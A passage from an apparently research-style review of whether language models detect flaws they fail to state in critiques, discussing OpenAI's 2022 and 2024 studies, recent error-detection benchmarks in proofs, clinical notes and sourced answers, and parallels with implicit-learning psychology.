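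The models also learned only by supervised fine-tuning, that is, by imitating the labelers' examples. Saunders and colleagues note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Their best model's critiques were still much less helpful than human ones, so critique had plenty of room to improve, and it was too early to conclude that the models couldn't express what they knew.

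Later researchers have gone beyond imitation. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic for code that learns first from examples and then from results. Another model revises its program using the critique, and the researchers run the new version to see whether it works. This rewards the critic for finding the flaw that matters, even if a labeler would not have mentioned it. *Critique-RL* reports that reinforcement learning raised a critic's accuracy at judging answers by 26.75 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on TheoremQA, a set of questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. That is an improvement in discrimination, which alone would widen the gap. To find out whether more training closes the gap, researchers have to measure both discrimination and critique after the same training.

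In the 2022 results, for summaries by these five models, the verdict score was a better guide to labelers' preferences than one critique, and apparently also than eight. That is a reason to look for knowledge that the critiques leave out, but it isn't enough to show that the models had such knowledge, because a discriminator can predict a labeler's preference without representing the flaw. The negative gaps also rule out a general rule that models detect more than they can express.

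It's also uncertain how far the summarization result extends to other realistic work. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks, but summarization couldn't test this, since OpenAI says that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. In his 2023 workshop talk, Leike said that a better task should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have a known right answer. Such tasks are hard to find because, when people can't evaluate the answers to a real problem, there is usually no other record of which ones are right. Summarization meets only the first condition. The synthetic tasks have known right answers, but people can easily check added numbers or sorted words. For the next experiments, Saunders and colleagues suggested coding, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about whole books.

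## Verdicts and explanations in studies from 2025 and 2026

Saunders and colleagues wanted the next experiments to use harder tasks, and several recent studies test how well language models find errors in mathematical proofs, medical notes and answers based on documents. These studies give some idea of how often newer models detect a flaw without locating or explaining it, but they don't measure the same gap as the 2022 paper.

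OpenAI fine-tuned its models to give verdicts, but the recent studies mostly prompt a model for a verdict and a reason in the same reply. Prompted verdicts may be less accurate than those the same model could give after fine-tuning, so these studies may underestimate the gap. A model that writes its reasons first can also base its verdict on them, whereas OpenAI's models gave the verdict before any explanation.

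Several studies also score explanations differently, counting one as correct only if the verdict is correct too. Under that rule a model can never explain more flaws than it detects, so the gap can't be negative, although it was for addition in 2022. A positive gap is therefore unsurprising in these studies, and its size and causes matter more than its sign.

### Finding the wrong step in a solution

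*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 worked solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three models from 2025 then judged the solutions.

In the localization test, a judge read the whole solution (typically 13 steps) and gave the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it found no fault. Giving any step number counted as detecting an error, but only giving the number of the altered step counted as locating it. The judges also read the original solutions to measure false alarms. The last column applies the earlier correction for guessing. For GPT-4.1, this gives (0.893 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) = 0.76.

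| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Altered step located | Original solutions flagged | Detection corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 90% |

The uncorrected gap is 26 to 33 percentage points. But the judges also flagged 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, which means many of their correct verdicts may be luck. Correcting for this reduces the gap to about 19 to 22 points.

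Part of the remaining gap probably arises because judges can report only one step number. A judge that wrongly flags step four in the original solution will probably flag it again in the altered one, and then cannot report the real error in step nine. On average, the judges pointed to a step that was too early, which fits this explanation. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges flag the first suspicious step and stop looking.

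In a separate test, a judge saw the solution only up to a chosen step and had to decide whether that step followed. GPT-4.1 rejected the altered step 83% of the time when asked about it, but had located it in only 58% of the full solutions. Telling a judge where to look removes most of the search, so this difference doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 already knew about the errors it had missed. Asking about every step in turn wouldn't reliably locate the error, because judges also reject sound steps. Even o4-mini, which had the fewest false alarms in this test, rejected 10.4% of the original steps. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, a judge would reject at least one step in 1 − 0.896¹² = 73% of solutions with twelve sound steps.

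Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task, and they warn that this limits any claim about what a judge can't do.

### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

A step number doesn't explain what is wrong with the step. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, also required an explanation. Their verification test has 888 proofs written by language models, for problems at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Experts with PhD-level training separated fatal errors from slips that are easy to repair. They checked each proof to the end because the fatal error often comes after the first error.

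Ten models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, judged whether each proof was valid and wrote a rationale. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the rationales with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time. On average, the share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower when a rejection counted only if its rationale matched the experts' analysis. The table shows five of the models.

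| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Gap (points) | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 14.2 | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the smallest gap of the models, but it isn't the best at explaining errors. It identified the right error in 35% of the invalid proofs, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5. Claude's gap is small because it rejected few proofs and usually gave a good reason when it did.

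Strict judges have larger gaps partly because they get credit for rejecting invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. If it rejects an invalid proof over the same sort of complaint, its verdict is correct but isn't evidence that it has unexpressed knowledge of the fatal error.

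Correcting for guessing reduces the average gap from 12.3 points to about 6. The correction is rough, since for GPT-5.2 it gives a slightly negative gap, which the scoring rule doesn't allow, so it evidently removes some verdicts that weren't lucky guesses. Some of the remaining gap may also come from incomplete rationales, because the comparison considered how many of the experts' errors a rationale covered. Still, GPT-5.5 is much more recent than any of the judges in C²-Faith, and even after the correction it rejected about 11% of the invalid proofs without giving an adequate reason.

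### Known errors in research papers

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. In one case, the authors commented on the revised version that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect. A model receives the original paper and must list where it finds errors.

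GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even when the researchers pooled the results of eight runs. It also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Some of these could be real, because authors disclosed only the errors they had noticed in their own papers.

This is a demanding test of whether a model can locate errors, but it can't show a discrimination–critique gap. Every paper contains an error, so a model that always answered "flawed" would be right every time, and the test can't measure false alarms. A model also gets credit for listing the right location, such as Lemma 5, even if its objection to the lemma is mistaken.

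The researchers built a smaller benchmark that requires a reason as well as a verdict. It has 16 attempted proofs of research-level results. Three are sound, and the other 13 contain 24 errors that mathematicians had described in referee reports. GPT-5.5 identified 54% of the errors when it checked each proof directly, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as a set of short, self-contained arguments and checked each one separately. Repeating the direct check found almost no further errors, which suggests that a model can repeatedly miss errors with one method and still be able to find some of them with another.

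That result is relevant to the 2022 experiments, which used eight critiques per summary. Even if more critiques of the same kind don't find the missing errors, the model may be able to find them another way. But the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had detected those errors during the direct check. The rewriting may have helped it search, and 16 proofs are too few to say much about the size of the benefit.

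### Checking an answer against its sources

The gap between verdicts and explanations is much smaller when the evidence of an error is in a document that the judge can read. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Eval-Pair Matrix* with questions that models answered from supplied passages. In one example, a passage says that attendance in the WNBA, the women's basketball league, rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season. A model changed the figure to 35% wherever it appeared in the passages, and other models then answered a question about attendance from the altered text.

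The judges were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They saw only the answer and the original passages, and had to flag any factual error, quote the wrong claim and cite the passage that contradicted it. They flagged 78% to 91% of the answers that had adopted the false fact, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer. When they flagged an error, they cited one of the passages that had been altered in 94.0% to 98.5% of cases. At most 6% of the flagged answers therefore had a wrong citation, so the gap on this measure is at most six points.

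The percentages cover only flagged answers, so they don't show whether the judges could have found the contradiction in the answers they let through. Citing an altered passage is also fairly easy, because the altered passages were the ones that stated the fact in question. A judge could often cite the right one by picking the passage most relevant to the question. The claims that judges quoted as wrong contained the false value less often, in 71.0% to 83.6% of cases. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to paraphrasing.

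Some answers gave the original fact even though the model had read the altered text. The judges gave 42 verdicts on such answers and never flagged an error, which is some evidence that they were responding to contradictions and not just citing relevant passages.

The explanations also helped correct some of the scoring. The automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted error, so a flag on any other answer looked like a false alarm. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 were valid objections to a different error. In one, an answer attributed new lease accounting rules to recent changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Grok's explanation was that the source attributed the rules to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Of the other three cases, two were labeling mistakes and one was unclear. The review found no real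 false alarms, but the sample was small and there was only one reviewer.

### Citing the right sentence in a medical note

The clinical results seem to show the opposite pattern, with models that can point to an error but can't judge it. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 openly available models on clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence. In one pair, the erroneous note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*.

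Each model saw one note at a time and had to quote its evidence, give an analysis and a confidence level, and answer whether the note contained an error. A pair counted as right only if the model flagged the erroneous note and cleared the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, got 28.0%. Gemma 3-4B got only 4.6% because it flagged almost every note. It flagged 94% of the erroneous notes but cleared only 7% of the correct ones.

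Zhang and Beheshti then examined the most common failure, in which a model flags both notes. They checked whether the evidence the model quoted from the erroneous note overlapped with the erroneous sentence, and compared this with choosing a sentence at random.

| Test set | Evidence overlaps the error (average of 15 models) | Random choice of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MEDEC (English) | 69% | 12.6% |
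| MedErrBench (English) | 87% | 9.3% |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 70% | 27.7% |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 42% | 10.1% |

The models clearly did better than chance at citing the right sentence. But in 38% of the failed pairs from MEDEC, they also cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note as an error. In the infection example, such a model would mark whichever bacterium the note named as wrong.

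A model can point to the erroneous sentence without recognizing the error. Someone with no medical training could underline the diagnosis in every note because an important mistake is likely to be there. They would often underline the erroneous sentence, but they would also underline the diagnosis if it were right. To recognize an error, a model has to respond differently to the correct version. Zhang and Beheshti accept that some of the overlap may come from how prominent a term is in the note, and they don't claim that a model understands the sentence it cites.

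The problem shows up only in these models' verdicts on the corrected notes. They gave the right verdict on the erroneous notes and often cited the right sentence, so they would have scored well on both detection and localization in a benchmark without corrected versions.

The models' verdicts do contain some information. Qwen 3-32B flagged about 69% of the erroneous notes and 49% of the correct ones. The difference of about 21 points should roughly equal the share of pairs in which it got both notes right minus the share in which it got both wrong. Since it got both right in 28% of pairs, it got both wrong in about 7%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was therefore right about four times out of five. Most of its failures came from giving both notes the same verdict.

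The 2022 method would have compared the verdict scores of the two notes in each pair. A discriminator that does this can pick out the worse note even if it rates both as probably flawed, so a general tendency to say "error" matters much less. The clinical study didn't compare scores in this way. It shows that these models' citations were often better than their yes-or-no answers, but a trained discriminator might have separated the notes much better. Stronger models may also do better. GPT-5 mini got 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15 models.

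### What a dataset needs

To count the flaws that a model detects but doesn't name, researchers need flawed answers with a record of what each error is and where it occurs, as well as sound answers that experts have checked. The record should cover all the serious errors. Otherwise, a judge that finds an unrecorded error will seem to be wrong, as happened with the apparent false alarms in Eval-Pair Matrix. With pairs of closely matched answers, like the clinical notes, researchers can check whether the judge is responding to the error.

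*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions that experts have either validated or annotated with specific errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Recchia and colleagues argue that most research on scalable oversight has only checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and has paid much less attention to whether they find the actual problem.

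The errors in these solutions are serious enough to produce a wrong final answer, so a judge could solve the problem itself, see that its answer differs and reject the solution without finding the mistake. Like the digit-sum check on an addition, this gives a correct verdict but no critique. The annotations are important because they let researchers identify each such case by comparing the judge's explanation with the real error. Researchers still have to collect an explanation for every answer, even when the verdict is "sound".

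Some benchmarks with "critique" in their name can't show a gap because they score only the verdict and ignore the explanation. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, asked 17 models to critique answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other kinds of reasoning. The critique score is an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "wrong" verdicts that are correct with the share of wrong answers that it catches. GPT-4's best score of 86 therefore means that it was good at discrimination, and the score would have been the same if all its explanations had been wrong. For two models trained to write critiques, Lin and colleagues extracted the verdict from the text and scored only that.

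In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to cost a particular number of points. Their main results compare the models' grades, from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. This comparison doesn't check whether a model found the planted errors, so a model can give the right grade after deducting points for the wrong thing.

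### Where explanations keep up with verdicts

Explanations came closest to being as reliable as verdicts when models checked answers against source passages. A judge detects errors in this task by finding two statements that disagree, so it usually has something to cite when it reaches a verdict. Explanations were less reliable than verdicts in long mathematical arguments, where a judge can reject a solution because of a false alarm, a minor slip or a different final answer. They were more reliable than verdicts only in the clinical notes, and only in the sense that models cited the right sentence more reliably than they judged it.

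The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different models and scoring rules. The 2022 results also don't fit well, because the discriminator still did better on 3-SAT, where a failing clause is easy to point to.

None of these studies repeats OpenAI's 2022 measurement on a current model, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. They show that newer models sometimes reject flawed work without giving the right reason, and that false alarms and strict grading account for much of the difference between verdicts and explanations.

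## What a discriminator's success shows

A discriminator's score is direct evidence that the model separates flawed answers from sound ones (premise 1), but much weaker evidence that it represents the flaw (premise 2). A model that rejects a flawed answer without naming the flaw may not represent the flaw at all.

### Knowing that there is a flaw and knowing which flaw

Suppose a mathematician receives a two-page proof of a famous conjecture from a stranger whose three earlier proofs were all wrong. She is almost sure this one is wrong too, without having read it. A colleague reads it and finds that Lemma 2 claims every bounded sequence of numbers converges. That is false, because the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... stays between 0 and 1 but never settles down. Both of them call the proof flawed, but only the colleague can write a critique that identifies the error.

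If someone insisted that the mathematician write a critique, she would have to write something vague or make something up. She would then have given a correct verdict and a useless critique without holding back anything about the proof.

She could even be the better discriminator. Suppose they both judge 100 proofs from strangers, of which 95 are flawed, and 100 from good journals, of which 5 are flawed. She rejects every proof from a stranger and accepts every proof from a journal, so she gets 190 of the 200 verdicts right, though she couldn't describe a single flaw. Her colleague reads every proof, finds the false step in 80 of the 100 flawed ones, and never rejects a sound one, so he gets 180 right.

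In an intermediate case, a reader who knows a counterexample to the theorem can be certain that the proof fails, and can say why the conclusion is false, but can't point to the faulty step. Similarly, checking a sum by adding up its digits can show that the sum is wrong without showing where the error is. A discriminator could have the same score in all of these cases.

### How a discriminator can be right without finding the flaw

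Saunders and colleagues worried that a discriminator might recognize a careless labeler by writing style. A similar shortcut could work even in their main measurement, where the model wrote both of the summaries being compared, because the model had learned to summarize by imitating labelers. One of its summaries might resemble a careless labeler's work more than the other. If the model copied the carelessness along with the style, the discriminator could pick the better summary without finding an error in either.

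Saunders and colleagues note that this can't happen in their synthetic tasks, where a program generated the training examples. Having one person write both versions, as in the honest and misleading pairs, also removes this cue, but the discriminator could still detect differences in how people write when they are trying to mislead.

A discriminator can also score well by judging how hard the question is instead of whether the answer is sound. In a hypothetical test, half of the questions are easy, and 90% of the answers to them are sound. The other half are hard, and 90% of the answers to them are flawed. A discriminator that uses only the question's difficulty, and calls every answer to a hard question flawed, catches 90% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The earlier correction for guessing barely helps, since it gives (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.89, so the discriminator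 still appears to recognize 89% of the flaws.

The 2022 comparison of two answers to the same question rules out this shortcut. A test that scores answers one at a time rules it out only if the test includes both a sound and a flawed answer to each question.

Planting a flaw in an answer can leave signs of editing, and researchers can control for this by also making harmless edits. In his 2023 workshop talk, Leike said that an edit could also fix a problem in an answer, although planting one is usually easier. His remark suggests a second control, in which researchers add a flaw to half of the answers and remove one from the other half, so that signs of editing no longer predict which version is flawed.

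Even with all of these controls in place, a discriminator can succeed without representing the flaw. The digit check works on two answers to the same question by the same writer, whether or not anyone has edited them. So does solving the problem independently and comparing the final answers. Controls for irrelevant features don't remove these methods, because the methods provide good evidence that something is wrong with the answer.

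Researchers could test premise 2 more directly by having the discriminator score different changes to a wrong answer. The earlier sum, 412 + 305 = 727, fails the digit check. Changing the answer to 717 corrects it. Changing it to 726 leaves it wrong but still passes the check, because 7 + 2 + 6 = 15 and 1 + 5 = 6. A discriminator that relied on the digit check would give 717 and 726 the same score, while one that represented the wrong digit should score 717 higher. For a proof, researchers could correct the false lemma in one copy and improve an unrelated passage in another, then see which change raises the discriminator's score. Neither of OpenAI's papers reports a test like this.

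### The discriminators in OpenAI's code study

OpenAI returned to the gap in 2024, in an appendix to the CriticGPT paper by McAleese and colleagues, who again included Leike. They said they wanted to find out how much of "what the model knows" appeared in the critiques.

The test material came from a process called tampering, in which contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They could also run a critic model on the edited code, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic identifies a bug with probability p on each attempt, the bug passes this check with probability 1 − p³. The chance of passing is 87.5% for a bug that the critic identifies half of the time, and about 14% for one that it identifies 95% of the time.

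The check therefore mainly removed bugs that critics found easy. The researchers didn't enforce it strictly, and they updated the critic twice while collecting the data. It should still have put critics at some disadvantage compared with discriminators, because nobody selected bugs for being hard to discriminate.

The discriminators were language models fine-tuned on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. Training minimized log-loss, a penalty of −ln(p) when the model gives the correct label a probability of p. The penalty is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so it is large when the model is confident and wrong. McAleese and colleagues wanted the best discriminators they could get, so they added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and chose the mixture that worked best for detecting tampering in held-out examples.

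Small models struggled to tell tampered code from untampered code, but performance improved smoothly with model size. McAleese and colleagues also wanted to confirm that no trivial cue gave away the inserted bugs, and the small models' difficulty supports that. That difficulty doesn't rule out cues that only larger models detect, and the researchers report no test with harmless edits.

The discriminators' scores were a poor guide to how well the critics did. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confident that code with an inserted bug was fine, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

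McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was "an insufficient means" of extracting what the model knows, because the critic succeeded in so many cases where the discriminator failed. They left the gap itself to future work and gave no figure for it.

Lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the 54%. The contractors who rated the critiques could see a description of the inserted bug, and they agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about any other question on the form.

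It's less clear that the critics knew about these bugs. A code critique usually contains several comments. On the "/safedir" program, CriticGPT also objected that the program opened files only for reading and that it printed error messages. The researchers say it overstated the severity of issues like these. They also found that longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs caught more real ones. Some of the 54% may therefore come from long lists of complaints that happened to include the right one.

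Critics also have an easier task in one respect, because they don't have to decide whether there is a bug. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained an inserted bug, which encouraged it to look for something to criticize. A model can pick out the most suspicious line in a program without being able to tell whether that line is wrong, much as the clinical models cited the same sentence in the erroneous note and the correct one. Researchers could test for this by running the critics on the code as it was before the bugs were inserted and measuring how often they make the same criticism.

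The discriminator's labels may also have been part of the problem. In the test, a program was labeled bad only if a contractor had inserted a bug. But ChatGPT's original code could already have bugs, and a discriminator that noticed one and called the program bad would be marked wrong. McAleese and colleagues say that inserted bugs differ a lot from the errors models make naturally, and that CriticGPT, after training on inserted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A discriminator trained for this test could have learned to ignore the same errors.

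Whatever the explanation, critics named many bugs that the discriminator missed. As the overlap calculation showed, such cases lower the measured gap without lowering the number of bugs that a model detects but doesn't name. If the 10% refers to programs with inserted bugs, these cases alone make up 5.4% of the bugs.

### Leike's argument that fine-tuning can reach what the model knows

In the 2023 interview with Filan, Leike had given a reason to expect more from discriminators. Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights at once, which gives it access to all of the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text, including its hidden states). If those activations contain the knowledge that some code is bad, a discriminator trained properly on enough data should be able to extract it.

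Leike also gave a rough estimate of how much data that would take. Suppose one neuron, a single unit in the network, is on when the code is bad and off when it is good. The number of labeled examples needed to find it would be the logarithm of the number of neurons. Leike gave only this rule, and he said as he gave it that models don't really work this way.

For a model with a billion neurons, the calculation goes as follows. Each label rules out every neuron that disagrees with it. If the uninformative neurons behave like coin flips, that is about half of them, so one label leaves 500 million candidates, two leave 250 million, and so on. Since

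2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion,

about 30 labels are enough to get down to one. With 30 randomly chosen examples, though, there would still be about one wrong neuron on average that had agreed with every label by luck. With 40 examples, the chance of any such neuron surviving is less than one in a thousand. Either number is tiny next to the number of verdicts that OpenAI collected for summarization.

The estimate isn't very sensitive to some of its assumptions. If the knowledge is in a particular pair of neurons, and the rule for combining them is known, there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs and the number of labels rises to 59. For a group of ten neurons, it is about 280. Random errors in the labels also have a limited effect. For a single neuron, the information-theoretic minimum is about 56 labels if one label in ten is wrong, and 160 if one in four is wrong.

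Other assumptions matter more. Leike himself points out in the interview that neural networks represent many concepts with each neuron and spread each concept over many neurons. The discriminator therefore has to learn how to weight many activations, not just which few to read. This takes far more examples and leaves more room for combinations that fit the training labels but have nothing to do with flaws. Fine-tuning also works by making many small changes that reduce errors on the training examples, not by elimination, so a shortcut that reduces those errors quickly may leave few from which to learn anything else.

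Systematic errors in the labels are worse than random ones. Suppose reviewers label code as good or bad, and one neuron tracks whether the code is bad while another tracks whether it looks bad to a typical reviewer. The second neuron matches every label, including the mistaken ones, so a search for the neuron that best fits the labels will find the wrong one, and more data will make this more certain.

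This was Filan's worry in the interview, and Leike called it a valid concern and one of the main things to find out about scalable oversight. He proposed having AI systems plant the flaws, so that the labels don't depend on a person's ability to find them. People would still have to confirm that the altered version is worse, but they could do this by checking the stated reason, which is much easier than searching for a problem. When Filan pressed him, Leike conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for these labels.

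A further assumption is that the activations contain the knowledge when the model gives its verdict. A model that reads a program and immediately scores it has only done the computation that reading involves. If it would recognize a bug only after working through an example in writing, its activations don't yet contain knowledge of the bug for fine-tuning to extract. The model can still find the bug while writing a critique. This would explain some of the cases in which critics caught bugs that the discriminator had missed, although McAleese and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

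Conversely, fine-tuning on a lot of data can teach a model to recognize flaws it couldn't recognize before. The mixture of good and bad code in the 2024 study may have had some of this effect. The discriminator's success would then show what a model can learn, but give little evidence of what the original model knew and failed to mention.

### Why critiques sometimes do better than verdicts

The same considerations help explain why Saunders and colleagues found negative gaps in some of their synthetic tasks. Their main explanation is that the oracle checked the critiques but not the verdicts, so the model could offer critiques it had little confidence in, and the oracle would discard the wrong ones.

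Their reading-comprehension task, RACE, shows how much this can help. In the paper's example, a passage comes with two questions, each with four options, and the model answers one wrong. A valid critique has to name that question and give the right option. A critic that guesses blindly picks the right question half the time, and then the right option from the remaining three a third of the time, so one in six of its critiques is valid.

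Now suppose the choice is between this answer and a fully correct one. The oracle never accepts a critique of the correct answer, so a valid critique settles the matter. Otherwise the choice is a coin flip. The blind critic therefore leads to the right choice with probability

1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 7/12, or about 58%.

Given one right and one wrong answer, a discriminator that guesses blindly picks the right one 50% of the time. If a critic finds the error in a share c of wrong answers, a judge who relies on it and guesses when it finds no error picks the right answer in (1 + c)/2 of pairs. When c is 60%, a discriminator has to pick the right answer 80% of the time, without help, to match that judge.

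The critique figure measures the model and the checker together, so a negative gap of this kind doesn't mean that the model can describe flaws it hasn't detected. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the discriminator would do better than the critiques in these tasks if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the oracle, but they didn't investigate this. They expected the advantage from the oracle to be small for very large models, because checking a critique is simple compared with finding one. They also regarded any advantage that remains as a real benefit of having a person involved. That seems right if the aim is to help reviewers, but the advantage makes it harder to measure what the model knows.

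Saunders and colleagues' other explanation is that writing a critique can help the model judge the answer. The verdict score comes from the probabilities for a single token. To write a critique of 30 tokens, the model runs about 30 times, and each time it can use what it has already written. They say this could make critiques better than verdicts even in very large models, and that the same concern applies to any comparison that doesn't equalize computation.

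OpenAI's models gave their verdict before the critique, so the verdict couldn't benefit from writing it. Researchers could change this by letting the discriminator reason first, but the reasoning would then often contain the critique. If a model reasoned to a verdict of "flawed" and still left the flaw out of its critique, that would be much better evidence of unexpressed knowledge than a score alone.

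### How much the wording of the question matters

Researchers who prompt a model for verdicts, instead of fine-tuning it, have to decide how to ask. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that this choice can make a very large difference in models that process both images and text. Each model saw an image, a short description of a social situation, and a chain of reasoning that ended in a moral judgment, such as "morally acceptable". It had to report whether the reasoning contained an error and, if so, what type.

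The researchers took chains of reasoning that annotators had approved and made one change to each. They deleted a step that the judgment depended on (an omission), reversed a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one (a contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text (a hallucination). They then compared three prompts. The last column of the table shows the results corrected for guessing.

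| Prompt | Omissions flagged | Sound chains flagged | Omissions recognized, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| Prompt based on the types of error | 79% | 20% | 74% |
| Prompt aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The change from 31% to 79% is the most informative result because the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, so the prompt based on error types didn't just make the models flag more chains of every kind. With the prompt aimed at omissions, much of the further increase did come from flagging more chains of every kind, including half of the sound ones. The prompt's wording made little difference to how often the models caught contradictions and hallucinations.

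The exact percentages call for some caution because, in the paper's main results, the six models caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, apparently with the same prompt that produced 79% in this comparison. The task is also unusual, since people can disagree about which steps a moral argument has to spell out.

Repeating the same question seems to help much less than asking a better one. In a separate check on 50 chains of each kind, Park and colleagues asked for five verdicts on every chain. Individual verdicts caught omissions 28.4% of the time. If each verdict had an independent 28.4% chance of catching an omission, at least one of the five would have caught it in 81% of cases. The actual figure was only 42%, so the misses were concentrated in the same chains.

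The reworded prompt contained no information about any particular chain, so a model that flagged an omission only after the rewording already had the ability to flag it. A low discrimination score can therefore be a failure of elicitation. But this doesn't show that the model had noticed the omission under the generic prompt without reporting it. The new wording may have made it check for something it would otherwise have missed. Or it may have noticed the missing step but judged the step too obvious for its omission to count as an error. Park and colleagues suggest this as one reason some of their human participants didn't flag omissions.

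The difference of 48 percentage points is about four times the average gap between verdicts and explanations in the recent test on advanced mathematical proofs. If researchers measuring a discrimination–critique gap use one wording to ask for verdicts and another to ask for critiques, the wording alone could produce a large gap in either direction. Fine-tuning reduces this problem because the model learns from examples what counts as a flaw, but it also picks up the labelers' idea of a flaw.

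### What a discriminator score can stand for

A discriminator score measures how well a model predicts a particular set of labels with a given method of training or prompting and a given amount of computation. If the test includes sound answers and the discriminator rarely flags them, a good score supports premise 1 for similar answers. It supports premise 2 only if researchers have also shown that the score responds to the flaw itself, for example by comparing the effect of repairing the flaw with the effect of changing another part of the answer. Probes trained on the model's hidden states need the same kind of test because they can pick up the same shortcuts.

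The discriminator's score can overstate or understate what a model knows about flaws. This matters most when the gap is small, because a bug the model could recognize adds nothing to the gap if the discriminator and the critique both miss it.

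## Whether the critique task is a fair test

Even if a discriminator responds to the flaws themselves, premises 3 and 4 are still unsettled. The critique task has to give the model a fair chance to state the flaw, and whoever scores the critiques has to recognize a correct statement. Psychologists have argued over both points for decades, because people can also sort cases correctly without being able to say how.

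### Letter strings and rules that nobody could state

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorize strings of letters like MTTV or VXVRXR. The strings looked arbitrary but came from an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to an end point spells a grammatical string. Participants then judged whether new strings followed the rules. They got about 35 of 44 right (79%), where guessing would have given 22, but they couldn't report the rules. Reber concluded that people learn such rules unconsciously and can use them in judgements but not describe them.

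OpenAI's argument in 2022 has the same form, with verdicts in place of classifications and critiques in place of stated rules. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and set two conditions for inferring it:

- The Information Criterion: the information that experimenters ask people to report must be the information that actually drives their performance.
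- The Sensitivity Criterion: the test of what people can report must pick up all of their relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, it should be at least as sensitive as the test of performance.

Experiments that ask participants for the rules of the grammar may fail the first condition, because participants may not have learned any rules. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, had some people study whole strings and others study only a list of the letter pairs that occur in them. The two groups' judgements of new strings didn't differ. People were very bad at rejecting strings with valid pairs in the wrong places, though better than chance. In a recognition test, participants could mostly tell the pairs they had seen from new ones, and this knowledge appeared sufficient to explain how well they classified strings. They could report what they had learned when asked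 about letter pairs.

Memory research gives a reason to worry about the second condition. Recognition tests detect memories that free recall misses, and the reverse doesn't hold. Asking people "What were the rules?" tests free recall. In a 1991 experiment that Shanks and St. John discuss, Zoltán Dienes and colleagues showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers revealed more knowledge than free reports did, and by one analysis this test was also more sensitive than the classification task.

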